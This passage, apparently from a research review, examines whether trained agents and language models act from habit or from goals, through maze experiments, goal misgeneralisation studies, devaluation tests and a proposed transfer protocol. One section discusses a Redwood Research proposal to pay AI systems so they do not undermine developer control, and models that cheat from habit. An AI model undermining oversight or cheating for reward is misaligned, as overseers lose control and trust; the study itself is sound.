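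Mini and colleagues also looked inside the network. About halfway through its calculation, the network produces 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each of which works like a rough map of the maze. In 11 of these channels, high numbers mark the position of the cheese. They replaced the numbers in these 11 channels with numbers from another maze and checked whether the network's preferred move at the split changed. Across 200 mazes, it changed 40% of the time if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but only 11% of the time if it was in the same place. Raising a single number in one channel often drew the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

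The channels therefore help to control where the agent goes, but they seem to carry information about where the cheese is, not how strongly it attracts the agent. To test this further, the researchers computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese. Removing this vector from the network's activity made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and in most of the mazes they examined, the agent behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the vector did not make the agent more likely to pursue the cheese, as it might have if the vector represented the strength of the attraction.

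A stored response could explain all these results. During training, the network repeatedly saw cheese, moved towards it and got a reward, so the sight of cheese may trigger moves in its direction. Cheese that looks close could be a stronger trigger, and changing the channels would make the network respond as if the cheese were somewhere else. A drive would have similar effects, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

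### Goals that outlast retraining

A maze network can also keep pursuing an old goal after training on a new one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent received 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. They first trained 12 agents, one for each combination of three colours and four shapes, then made eight copies of each and trained every copy on a red or black object, producing another 96 agents.

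They tested these 108 agents in mazes that contained two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training. For each pair, they ran an agent 100 times and recorded which object it reached first, if either.

The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. In this system, the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

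P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B) / 400))

An object that scores 200 points higher than another should win about 76% of the time. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used those scores to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. Excluding near-ties, 89.7% of the predictions were correct. This figure covers 298 agents, including 190 additional ones they had trained, many of them in mazes with an extra object that did not affect the reward.

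Each result is an average over 100 mazes in which the objects were in different places. If an agent preferred whichever object looked closer, as the cheese network may have done, averaging would mostly hide this. So although one score per object seems to fit a single, stable goal better than a collection of shards, the scores show only that the agents had consistent preferences overall. Their preferences could still have changed from one situation to the next.

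Agents retained a preference for the old object after training on a new one. For example, an agent trained to reach a blue diamond and then a cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. Across the agents trained in two stages, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than in agents never trained on them.

An existing preference could also limit the learning of a new one. If an agent had already learned to reach a red object of another shape, training on a red cross strengthened its preference for red but gave it only a weak preference for crosses. Brown and Young compare this to blocking in Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal that has learned that a tone predicts food learns little about a light later added to the tone.

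They explain both effects with a simple model of training. In a simplified version, an object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. Training raises both values equally until they add up to a target, and doesn't change the values of other features. The table shows what happens if the target is 2 and every feature starts at 0.

| Objects used in training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
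|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

After training on the red diamond, the agent already gives a red cross a value of 1 because it is red. The value must rise by 1 more to reach the target, and red and the cross shape share that increase equally. The cross shape therefore ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. The diamond shape's value stays at 1 throughout the second stage.

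Brown and Young's full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others and training on one feature to affect another. Once fitted to their agents, the model used an agent's training history to predict which of two objects the agent would favour, and it was right 87.7% of the time. A version that considered only the last stage of training was right 77.3% of the time. A version that included every stage but ignored their order was right 87.1% of the time, so the order usually mattered less than which objects the training had included.

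These results show that past reinforcement shapes what an agent pursues, as shard theory claims, but not how it does so. When the two goals shared no features and there was no extra object, nothing in the second stage resembled the first goal, so the agent could not learn that blue diamonds had stopped earning rewards. Its old preference could therefore reflect an outdated expectation of reward, a stored response or a drive.

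### Keys that open nothing

An object that used to be useful can attract an agent even when it serves no purpose. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-20B, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They gave the model a maze as a grid of symbols and instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. The model chose one move at a time.

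In some mazes, the model had to collect a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now did nothing. The model still picked up the key in 17% of about 100 runs. Of the moves that did not bring it closer to the goal, 75% were towards the key. However, such moves were rare, because 97% of its moves were the best available. The researchers also did not test the model in the same mazes without a key, so some of the wasted moves might have gone in that direction anyway.

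In another set of mazes, two equally short paths led to the goal, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, well above half, but half is the right comparison only if the model would choose evenly between the paths without the key. Arghal and colleagues ran the same mazes without the key but did not report how often the model took the path where the key would have been. Even if the key attracted the model, the attraction may have been weak, because a slight preference is enough to decide between two equally good paths.

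The model may have picked up keys because it expected them to be useful. The instructions for all these mazes said that keys "can unlock doors" and that the model had to pick up a key before opening a door. The grid had no doors, but the model could have misread it or followed the advice about keys without checking whether it applied.

In the same study, the researchers also trained a separate program to reconstruct mazes without keys or doors from the language model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. Some would have matched by chance, but many of the model's errors seem to have come from mistaken beliefs about the maze rather than from a drive toward something other than the goal. The researchers did not repeat this analysis for the useless keys.

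Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned during training to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and that its instructions did not always override this association. This could be a stored response, in which the word "key" prompts the model to get the key, or something like a drive. A simple test of the expectancy account would be to tell the model that there are no doors and that the key does nothing. If the model still went out of its way for the key, a mistaken belief about the key's usefulness would be a less likely explanation.

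Agents trained only in mazes can also collect keys they do not need. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) adapted a game from Langosco and colleagues in which a mouse collects keys and uses up one key to open each chest. The agent earns 1 point for each chest it opens and nothing for collecting keys. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key could open a chest. The test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so at least seven keys were useless.

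With standard training, agents continued to collect too many keys unless about 10% of their training mazes were of the kind used in the test. Agents trained on fewer of these mazes earned less from chests and carried more keys on average. A training method that selected mazes where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score largely prevented this. It worked even when mazes with many keys were very rare, but only if it could calculate that score exactly.

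The agent could see the whole maze, so it had enough information to work out that most of the keys were useless. But training had given it little reason to use that information. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, "go to any key you see" is a good rule. Detours also had little effect on the value of a reward, because the training method reduced it by only 0.1% for each step of delay. A 20-step detour before opening a chest would therefore reduce the reward's value by about 2%, provided the agent did not run out of time.

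A stored response is probably the simplest explanation for the extra keys. The agent may also have mistakenly expected each key to let it open another chest. Or keys may have become attractive in themselves, so that the agent pursued them whether or not any chests were left to open. The number of keys it carried is consistent with all three explanations.

### Why none of these is a transfer or devaluation test

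A transfer test requires training the cue and the action separately, and none of these experiments did that. The maze agents learned by moving towards objects they could see. Training strengthened the moves that led to a reward, so those objects could have come to trigger the moves directly. The language model's training is harder to trace, but it probably included many descriptions of people seeing a key in a game and picking it up.

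These experiments also lacked a separate cue, because the cheese and Brown and Young's coloured shapes each served as both cue and outcome. A rat that runs to a pellet it can see is not showing transfer. To test for transfer, an experimenter would need a separate signal, such as a change in wall colour, that had preceded cheese regardless of what the agent did. The experimenter would then test whether this signal changed an action the agent had learned without it.

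No one devalued an outcome either. The cheese and the chests kept their value, and Brown and Young's second stage of training replaced the old goal without making it worthless. Leaving the old object in the maze and no longer rewarding the agent for reaching it would not have been a proper devaluation test, because the agent would have learned directly that going there no longer earned a reward, which such a test has to prevent.

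The test with useless keys comes closest to outcome devaluation, but the experimenters changed what the keys could do and left the value of the chests the same. In a devaluation test, every key would still open a chest, but the agent would learn in separate training, without any keys, that chests were now worthless. The experimenter would then return the keys and count how many the agent collected. If the agent had learned that chests were worthless, and collected keys only to open them, it should leave the keys alone. If it kept collecting them, the sight of a key might be triggering either a stored response or a drive that does not depend on the value of the chests. Tests that change the reward in one part of an environment are a step toward this design.

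## Devaluing an outcome for a trained agent

Falling ill after eating pellets changes a rat's brain before it returns to the lever, but a network with frozen weights does not change after training, so information that an outcome has lost its value can reach it only through its input. If an experimenter only edited the program so that coins earned no reward, the agent would keep collecting them. This would not be evidence of a habit, because the agent would have had no way to detect the change.

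Suppose an agent has learned to press two switches. One releases a coin and the other a gem, and each is worth 1 point. The experimenter puts both switches out of reach, tries to teach the agent that coins are now worthless, then returns the switches and counts its presses on each. To teach the agent about the change, the experimenter can describe it in the agent's input, resume training with coins alone, or edit the agent's internal activity.

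### Telling, retraining and editing

An experimenter can tell a language model that coins are now worth nothing, or show it a record of somebody handing in coins and getting no points. Neither changes the weights, and starting a new conversation undoes the effect. But either message has the same drawbacks as an announcement to people, and it may also reduce effort in general. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, added "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" to a model's instructions, and the model did worse at building towers of blocks. Telling a model that coins are worthless could similarly reduce pressing on both switches, so the experimenter needs to compare the coin switch with the gem switch.

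Retraining is more like making a rat ill. The agent collects coins in a room without switches and receives no reward for them, and the training procedure adjusts its weights. But the same weights also control what it does at the switches. The adjustment could reduce pressing directly, without the agent using any knowledge of what the switch releases, or it could erase what the agent knows about gems.

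Devaluing the coins could also have no effect on what the agent does at the switches. Many agents have one part that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward, and only the training procedure uses the estimate. Worthless coins would lower the estimate, but they might change the agent's actions only in rooms like the one with the coins. Old preferences can persist through much further training, as they did when Brown and Young gave their agents a second goal.

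The experimenter can edit the agent by finding internal activity that represents the value of coins and altering it while the agent runs. This requires no message or further training, but the experimenter has to know what the activity represents. For example, removing the "cheese vector" from the maze network seems to have changed what the agent detected, not what cheese was worth to it. An edit may also damage the network more broadly, so the experimenter should check that unrelated abilities are intact.

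The choice of method can matter even when the behaviour looks the same. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) cites an experiment by Olsson and Phelps on fear of a face. Some people got a shock after seeing the face, some watched another person get one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups responded to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the people who had only been told about the shock no longer responded. A language model might likewise give up coins after a message but not after retraining, or the reverse. If it gave them up after a message, after retraining and after an edit, the result would be much harder to dismiss, because each method has different weaknesses.

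### Matching the controls of an animal experiment

Most controls from the animal experiments have a counterpart for agents:

| In animals | In a trained agent |
|---|---|
| Extinction test | Freeze the weights and keep rewards out of the agent's input |
| A second action and outcome | The gem switch |
| Consumption test | Offer a coin and a gem directly and record which the agent takes |
| Check that the subject knows what each action earns | Ask a language model, or read the prediction from a network's internal activity |
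| Control group | An identical copy that had the same amount of retraining, with coins that kept their value |

Some agents receive the latest reward as part of their input. If such an agent has a memory, it can learn during the test from the reward of 0 that follows every press. Removing the reward from the input may cause odd behaviour in an agent that has always had it. A safer method is to reset the agent's memory after each press and record only the first press after each reset. This yields many choices made without feedback, whereas a rat can provide only one.

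For the consumption test, the experimenter should offer the coin and the gem in both the room with the switches and the room used for retraining, because an agent may treat the two rooms as different situations, as Garrett and colleagues' simulated agent did.

For agents that cannot answer questions, researchers can train a small program called a probe to read the expected outcome from the agent's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the agent's network contains the information, but the agent may not use it when it chooses an action.

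As Schulz and Scheuber note, identical copies of an agent can act differently on the same input, because most agents choose partly at random. The experimenter must therefore compare many runs of each copy.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

Machine learning researchers already use a test that resembles devaluation by retraining. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), to find out whether a learning program is model-based.

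The agent moves around an environment with two end points, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. In the first phase, reaching T1 earns 4 points and reaching T2 earns 2. The agent trains from starting places all over the environment and learns to head for T1 from most of them.

In the second phase, T1 earns only 1 point. The agent always starts close to T1, in a zone that it cannot leave, so it learns the new reward without travelling to T1 from elsewhere. This phase corresponds to pairing pellets with illness while the lever is absent. T1 is now worth less than T2, so an agent that plans has a reason to go to T2 instead.

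In the third phase, the agent can again start anywhere and train in the whole environment. The experimenters regularly pause training, place the agent roughly halfway between T1 and T2, and record how often it goes to T2. They summarise the results as

regret = Σ (1 − f) × Δ

where f is the share of test runs that reach T2 at each pause and Δ is the number of training steps between pauses. If there are 1,000 steps between pauses and f is 0.2, then 0.7, then 1 from there on, the regret is 800 + 300 = 1,100. An agent that goes to T2 from the start of the third phase has a regret of 0.

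A program that learned a map of a small grid and planned with it had a regret of 0. Its regret stayed at 0 when van Seijen and colleagues made it learn ten times more slowly, or added irrelevant information that multiplied the number of situations by five. Two model-free programs, Sarsa and Q-learning, had regrets of 14.9 and 39.5 in the units of the published table. Without the first two phases, the experimenters could not tell the planning programs from the model-free ones, because a planning program that learns slowly can perform just like a model-free program that learns quickly.

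They then tested MuZero, a program that plans with a learned model and was the best at Atari games at the time. The task was to drive an underpowered cart up a hill or bring it to rest at the bottom. MuZero's best regret was about 2,200 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, so it used some of the new information about T1 but was far from ideal.

In one respect, this test is stricter than ordinary outcome devaluation, which an animal can pass with a successor representation instead of planning, as Carvalho and colleagues point out. A successor representation should mostly fail the LoCA test. It predicts where the agent will end up if it keeps behaving as it does now, and after the first phase that is usually T1. It predicts T1 even after a step towards T2, because the agent would then turn back. Lowering the reward at T1 therefore makes both directions look worse without making T2 look better.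 Consistent with this, published results show that programs whose predictions covered two or five steps of their current behaviour benefited no more from the first two phases than Q-learning did.

### Why agents that plan can still fail

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) objected that regret depends partly on ordinary relearning in the third phase. They instead scored agents during the second phase, freezing the weights for each evaluation and starting the agents from places throughout the environment.

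Three planning programs had done equally well in the first phase, but only one of them then learned to go to T2. One of the others updated its estimates only for its current location, so the change at T1 never affected its estimates outside the zone around T1. Both unsuccessful planners earned less than Sarsa, which kept going to T1 and collecting 1 point, while they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. An experimenter who counted only visits to T1 would have seen a drop and might have concluded that these two planners had adapted.

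Wan and colleagues also tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn from images to predict what will happen and how much reward will follow. Both learned to move a simulated arm to T1, the better of two targets, but neither adapted when T1 lost value, because they keep training on a store of past experience. When the store was large, old records of T1 earning 4 points outweighed the new ones. When the experimenters emptied it before the second phase, the agents learned the new value of T1 but forgot the rest of the environment.

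*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) measured these errors in DreamerV2. With a large replay buffer, the model predicted about 2.5 points at T1 instead of 1. Since T2 was worth 2, an agent with that prediction should usually still go to T1, however well it plans. With a small buffer, the model predicted T1 correctly but no longer predicted the reward at T2. Judged by behaviour alone, either agent could appear to be acting from habit when it was acting on a wrong prediction about an outcome.

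They fixed this by discarding old records only near each new one. The agent then quickly lost its outdated records of T1 but kept its records of everywhere else. With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a simpler planning program all adapted. In one small grid world, the store needed only about 25,600 records, while the best ordinary version still failed with 1.8 million. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) later reported PlaNet and Dreamer agents that adapted faster still.

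These experiments test a learning method rather than a fixed policy, because the weights keep changing until each evaluation. They also differ from proper devaluation because the agent keeps moving towards T1 during the second phase and gets less reward for it. If T1 is on the left, a network might learn that moving left now brings less reward and apply this everywhere, without any planning. In the example with switches, the experimenter should prevent this by having the agent collect the worthless coins with movements it doesn't use to press the switches.

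### An agent that becomes inflexible with practice

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) varied the length of training to look for habits, which none of the studies above did. Its agent has two networks. The control network chooses every action, and the default network learns to imitate it. Noise in the default network's weights keeps the default network simple. Training rewards the agent for earning points and penalises the control network for departing from the default.

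The default network learns something like habits. In one simulation, a signal showed the agent which of two places to go to, and one of them was the goal in 90% of training runs. The complete agent followed the signal, but when the researchers removed the control network, the agent went to the more common goal regardless of the signal.

In another simulation, pressing a lever earned 1 point half the time, and the alternative, called leisure, always earned 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, pressing stopped earning points. Leisure still earned 0.1 in one version, but in the omission version it now sometimes earned an extra point, for an average of 0.6. The longer the agent had trained before the change, the more it still pressed after 750 further trials. Removing the default network weakened this effect, much as rats without a working dorsolateral striatum stay flexible after long training.

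A little mathematics shows why. If the default network stays fixed and pressing earns nothing, the best compromise between reward and penalty for a single choice is

P(press) = d / (d + (1 − d) × e^(r/α))

where d is the default network's probability of pressing, r is the average reward for leisure, and α is the weight of the penalty, which was 0.1 in this simulation. The table shows the resulting probability of pressing.

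| Default network's probability of pressing | Leisure pays 0.1 | Leisure pays 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | less than 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.20 |

A strong default can therefore keep the agent pressing for no reward, especially when the alternative is only slightly better. In the simulation, the default network also changes, but slowly, so the agent eventually stops pressing.

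This is good evidence that training can produce habit-like behaviour in an artificial agent, though the designers gave this agent a part suited to forming habits. It is also not a devaluation test, because both networks kept learning after the change, so unrewarded presses could weaken pressing directly. In addition, pressing produced only a number, with no coin or pellet that could lose its value separately. Moskovitz and colleagues call the version that left leisure unchanged "contingency degradation", but it had no free rewards and was closer to extinction.

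### Brief training, long training and a copy that only reads about it

Schulz and Scheuber propose a full devaluation experiment. They want to know whether an agent could help to explain compulsive behaviour in people, which might come from weak goal-directed control or from excessively strong habits. Their agent earns rewards by responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for a long time. The experimenter then devalues an outcome, either by removing its reward in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it is worthless, and tests both copies without feedback. If an agent keeps responding for the worthless outcome, two further checks help to explain why:

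| Explanation | Which copies persist | Knowledge of what each response earns | After silencing the path from cue to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Both, to a similar degree | Poor | The agent still persists |
| Excess habit | Only the one with long training | Good | The agent stops |

Silencing means blocking the part of the network through which a cue directly triggers a response. It provides the best evidence of the three, but only in an agent whose habits and goal-directed choices depend on parts that researchers can separate. Even Moskovitz and colleagues' agent is less suitable than it looks, because its default network affects actions only through training. Switching that network off once the weights are frozen would not change the agent's actions.

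Comparing training lengths is also difficult because once an agent reliably makes the rewarded response and predicts the reward correctly, few errors are left to correct, so thousands of extra trials may barely change the weights. If long training made no difference to the test result, the experimenter would have to check whether it had changed the network at all.

Devaluation results are harder to interpret for a language model than for a rat, because the model's training data may include textbooks explaining that animals with long training keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. If the model keeps pursuing an outcome after it has been devalued, it may have formed a habit, or it may be reproducing the behavior those textbooks describe.

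Schulz and Scheuber therefore add a "told copy", which is the model from before the training with the training history in its input, either in words or as the original examples. The experimenter devalues the outcome and tests this copy like the others. Suppose the model with long training chooses the worthless outcome in 40% of trials. If the told copy also does so in 40%, reading the history was enough to produce this behavior, and the experiment is no evidence that practice created a habit. If the told copy does so in only 5%, the training had an effect that reading the history did not.

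That conclusion requires evidence that the told copy can use such a description in some other task, since a small model might ignore a long history. It also leaves open the possibility that rewards strengthen a character the model learned from text, such as a stubborn gambler, and that this character causes the persistence. Silencing would help distinguish these explanations only if it affected the supposed habit and left the character intact.

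Nobody has run this experiment yet. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies that describe machines in psychiatric terms or produce comparable states in them, and none used a told copy.

### Agents that learn from their input

Some agents can learn a lot without changes to their weights. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on many small mazes. In each maze, it received a record of another agent's exploration and had to choose the best move from a given place. With its weights frozen, it reached the reward in new mazes almost as well as possible, even when the record contained only one rewarded visit. It took shortcuts through places missing from the record in more than 60% of the relevant tests, compared with 2% for random choices.

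An agent like this could learn from its input that an outcome has been devalued, without understanding language. The experimenter would add a few steps to the record in which coins earn nothing and no switch is visible. Since this transformer never trained on text, it could not be reproducing a textbook description of habits, so the experiment would not need a told copy.

However, a failure to adjust would be hard to interpret. The reward stayed in one place throughout each of Fang and Rajan's mazes, so nothing in those mazes would have taught the transformer that later records can override earlier ones. An experimenter would first have to train it on tasks in which other outcomes gain and lose value, and then devalue coins for the first time in the test. Even a success would not show that the agent plans in the usual sense. Fang and Rajan examined the network's internals and found that its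 method matched neither standard model-free learning nor standard planning. It appeared to store partial calculations along with its memories and use them when choosing.

### Correcting for ability

An agent may also keep pressing the coin switch because it is bad at the task. Everitt and colleagues deal with a similar problem by asking how much of its ability a language model uses in pursuit of a goal. Their measure is

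goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (achievable score − random score)

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool that gives slightly different answers each time. The researchers first test how accurately the model can measure a single block when that is its only job. From this they calculate how tall a tower it could build if it measured equally well in the larger task. Suppose random choices give a tower of 15 cm, and the model could reach 18 cm but actually reaches 17 cm. It gains 2 cm of a possible 3 cm over random choices, so its goal-directedness is 2/3.

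Most of the models Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because the models measured each block fewer times when measuring was only part of the task. But a high score does not rule out habit, since a model that always measures carefully, whatever the result is worth, would also score well. Everitt and colleagues also note that they measured only the pursuit of goals stated in the instructions, so the method would miss a goal triggered by a cue.

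The correction could still be useful in a devaluation test. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time about which of two switches releases gems. After coins lose their value, it presses the gem switch 65% of the time, compared with 50% for random pressing. The agent has made half of the shift that its knowledge allows, (65 − 50) / (80 − 50), although the raw 65% looks close to indifference.

### Whether satisfying an AI's preference devalues it

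Rats work less for a food once they have eaten their fill of it. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes making AI systems safer in a similar way. Developers would give a model whatever it wants that they can easily provide, such as a high score, as long as they do not catch it undermining their control. The essay compares this with hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so it is wise to make sure that they can eat honestly.

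To find the right payment, developers would offer the model a choice between a guaranteed payment and, say, a 99% chance of the cheap outcome it most prefers. If the model is indifferent between the two, the payment is worth 99% as much to it as that outcome, so cheating can gain it very little. The author tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with donations to charity. The model reluctantly chose a donation in one attempt and rejected both options in the other. It mostly denied having such preferences, so the attempts provide little evidence about whether the method works.

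Rewarding the model in this way is not outcome devaluation, despite the comparison with hunger. A full rat has already eaten, so another pellet is worth less to it. The model gets its reward at the end of each task, if it has behaved, and the threat of losing that reward works only if the reward still motivates it. The essay also allows developers to deliver a reward by calculating a weight update that they never apply to the model in use. That model's only information about its rewards would then come from its input or its earlier training. To test for real satiation, an experimenter could show one copy of the model a record of having already received the highest possible score, and see whether it then did less for further points but just as much for other outcomes.

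The proposal is closer to an omission schedule. If honest work always earns the payment and cheating earns it 90% of the time, the contingency between cheating and payment is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. A model that cheats to get the payment then has a reason to stop, but one that cheats from habit may carry on, like the rats and the two-network agent that kept pressing after long training.

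## A transfer test for trained agents and what its results would show

Devaluing coins can show whether an agent presses a switch to get them, but the experimenter also needs a transfer test to show how a cue would change its pressing. A search of preprint servers, PubMed and the wider web up to December 2026 found no transfer test run on a trained neural network or a language model, so the experiment described here is a proposal.

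The closest published work is a simulation of a rat. In *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction*, Okitsu and Sakai (2026) programmed an agent that moves between two levers and a food tray and predicts, a few steps ahead, which food each move will bring. They trained it separately with cues and with levers. It then pressed a lever more during the cue for that lever's food than during the cue for the other food. In another simulation, the agent pressed less for a food when they changed its value from 1 to −1, although the drop was smaller after long training. They did not combine the two tests, and they had no third food to measure general transfer. An older model of devaluation in rats, *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation*, leaves transfer for future work.

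### The protocol

The agent acts in a small grid world that contains coins, gems and rings, each worth 1 point at first. Four patterns can appear on the walls: stripes, dots, checks and waves.

The cue room has no switches, and the program ignores any move the agent chooses. Stripes appear for ten steps, and then a coin drops onto the agent's square. Dots come before a gem, and checks before a ring. Waves appear just as often, but nothing follows them. They serve as a baseline, like the unpaired cue that *Motivational control of habits* describes in experiments with animals and people.

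In the cue room, the experimenter should switch off all updates to the part of the agent that chooses actions, and train the agent only to predict what it will see next and how many points it will get. Ignoring the agent's moves is not enough, because many training procedures strengthen whatever action came before a reward, even if the action had no effect. An agent that happened to choose "left" before a reward while the stripes were showing could become more likely to choose "left" whenever it sees stripes, and the test has to exclude this kind of link.

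The switch room has blank walls. Pressing one switch drops a coin onto the agent's square half the time, and pressing the other drops a gem half the time. Each press subtracts 0.1 points, but the agent can also wait without losing any. The coins land on the agent rather than in a tray because a cue for food can draw an animal to the tray, so that it presses less. Okitsu and Sakai's simulated rat had this problem too, and a cue raised its pressing less the more cue training it received.

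Rats usually finish one kind of training before they start the other. A network might forget the first while it learns the second, so the agent should alternate between the two rooms throughout training.

Next, the experimenter makes three copies of the trained agent and puts each in a third room, which has neither switches nor patterns. Coins drop there too, but they are worth 1 point to one copy, 0 to another and −1 to the third. (A message or an edit could replace this retraining.) A fourth copy learns that both coins and gems are now worth 0.

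In the test, the experimenter freezes the agent's weights and shows the patterns in the switch room for the first time. On each trial, the experimenter clears the agent's memory, shows one pattern, records the agent's first choice and ends the trial before anything can drop.

The whole procedure needs repeating with the roles swapped. There are 24 ways to assign the four patterns to their roles and two ways to assign the switches, which makes 48 versions. If stripes make the agents favour the left switch in every version, the agents are responding to how stripes look. If stripes make them favour the coin switch only in the versions where stripes came before coins, the effect depends on what the stripes predicted.

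Checks test for general transfer, because they predict rings and neither switch has ever produced a ring. General transfer would make the agent more likely to press both switches, so the agent needs the option of waiting. Suppose that with waves on the wall it chooses the coin switch, the gem switch and waiting equally often, so that it presses a switch 67% of the time. If checks double the odds of each switch relative to waiting, the ratio of the three choices becomes 2 to 2 to 1, and the agent presses a switch 80% of the time. Without the waiting option, the agent would still divide its presses equally between the switches, and the experimenter would see no change.

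### What each explanation predicts

The formula for people's choices also works here:

log-odds of coin switch over gem switch = b × [p(coin) × v(coin) − p(gem) × v(gem)] + d(cue)

As before, p is the estimated chance that a switch will produce its object, v is what the object is worth to the agent, and d(cue) is whatever the cue adds by other means. Suppose b, the weight of expected value, is 4, and p is 0.5 for both switches when waves are on the wall. The cost of a press is the same for both switches, so it cancels.

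The table shows how much stripes would change the log-odds compared with waves. The percentages are the share of presses that go to the coin switch.

| What the cue on the wall does | Coin 1, gem 1 | Coin 0, gem 1 | Coin −1, gem 1 | Coin 0, gem 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves: nothing | 0 (50%) | 0 (12%) | 0 (2%) | 0 (50%) |
| Stripes, belief only: p(coin) rises to 0.8 | +1.2 (77%) | 0 (12%) | −1.2 (0.5%) | 0 (50%) |
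| Stripes, drive only: d is 1.2 | +1.2 (77%) | +1.2 (31%) | +1.2 (6%) | +1.2 (77%) |
| Stripes, mixture: p(coin) rises to 0.65 and d is 0.6 | +1.2 (77%) | +0.6 (20%) | 0 (2%) | +0.6 (65%) |
| Stripes, belief about both: p(coin) rises to 0.65 and p(gem) falls to 0.35 | +1.2 (77%) | +0.6 (20%) | 0 (2%) | 0 (50%) |

While coins keep their value, every version of the stripes has the same effect, so a transfer test without devaluation could not tell them apart. Devaluing coins alone separates a pure belief from a pure drive, but it cannot separate the mixture from a belief that stripes mean "coins, not gems". Eder and Dignath's lemonade results are similarly ambiguous because they fit either of the bottom two rows. The fourth copy of the agent distinguishes these two cases, because a belief about which worthless object is available gives no reason to prefer either switch.

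Even this test would miss one kind of drive. If stripes made coins 1.6 times as attractive without changing p(coin), the results would match the "belief only" row in every column. To detect such a drive, the experimenter has to measure the agent's expectations as well as its choices.

The experiment needs many trials because the percentages are small. With coins at −1, an agent would press the coin switch about 18 times in 1,000 choices with waves on the wall. With stripes on the wall, it would press the switch about 57 times if stripes produced a drive and about 5 times if they only changed its belief. An experimenter can easily run 10,000 trials on a program, but 10,000 trials on one network are like 10,000 trials on one rat. The experiment therefore also needs many networks trained from different random starting points.

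Dividing d by b gives the strength of the drive in points. In the table this is 1.2 / 4 = 0.3, so stripes would increase the agent's preference for the coin switch as much as an extra 0.3 points would. The experimenter can check this figure by deducting more and more points for using the coin switch until the preference disappears.

### Calibration on agents of known construction

The experimenter should first run the whole protocol on agents whose workings are known. If the test indicates a drive in an agent that has none, or fails to detect one that a programmer built in, its results on other agents are weak evidence about their drives.

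The simplest agent to start with is a model-free one that stores a value for each switch under each wall pattern in a table. It has never encountered stripes and switches together, so it has no stored values that would make stripes favour either switch. Devaluing coins in another room should not affect its pressing either. If stripes did make it press the coin switch more, the training would have accidentally linked the two.

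Agents that use a successor representation should adjust to the devaluation. In simulations in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), these agents and model-based ones adapted quickly to a change in rewards, while a model-free agent could not. The successor agents could fail if they had seldom visited the newly rewarded places, so the experimenter should make sure that each agent presses both switches often during training. *Neuro-Nav* (2022), a software library that includes such agents, reports the same difference after a change in rewards. After a change in the layout of the environment, only the model-based agent adapted. Adding a layout change to the protocol would therefore help to identify planners, which the devaluation check cannot do. Wan and colleagues similarly note that a perfect score on the LoCA test shows that a method adapts, but little about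 how.

The effect stripes should have is less clear for agents that predict outcomes. In the cue room, a coin followed the stripes whatever the agent did. An agent that has learned this correctly expects an extra coin whether it presses the coin switch, presses the gem switch or waits. The extra coin adds the same amount to every option, so it doesn't affect the agent's choice. A good planner may therefore show no transfer, unless it takes the stripes as a sign of which switch is working.

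Okitsu and Sakai's agent showed transfer because it could eat only one kind of food at a time. It added the food that a cue predicted to the food that a lever predicted. If the foods matched, the agent expected two portions of the same food. If they differed, it expected one portion of each, but could eat only one of the two foods at each step. The transfer disappeared when Okitsu and Sakai shortened the agent's planning so that it no longer looked as far ahead as eating. The transfer was an effect of changed expectations, which were mistaken because the cue did not increase the amount of food the lever delivered.

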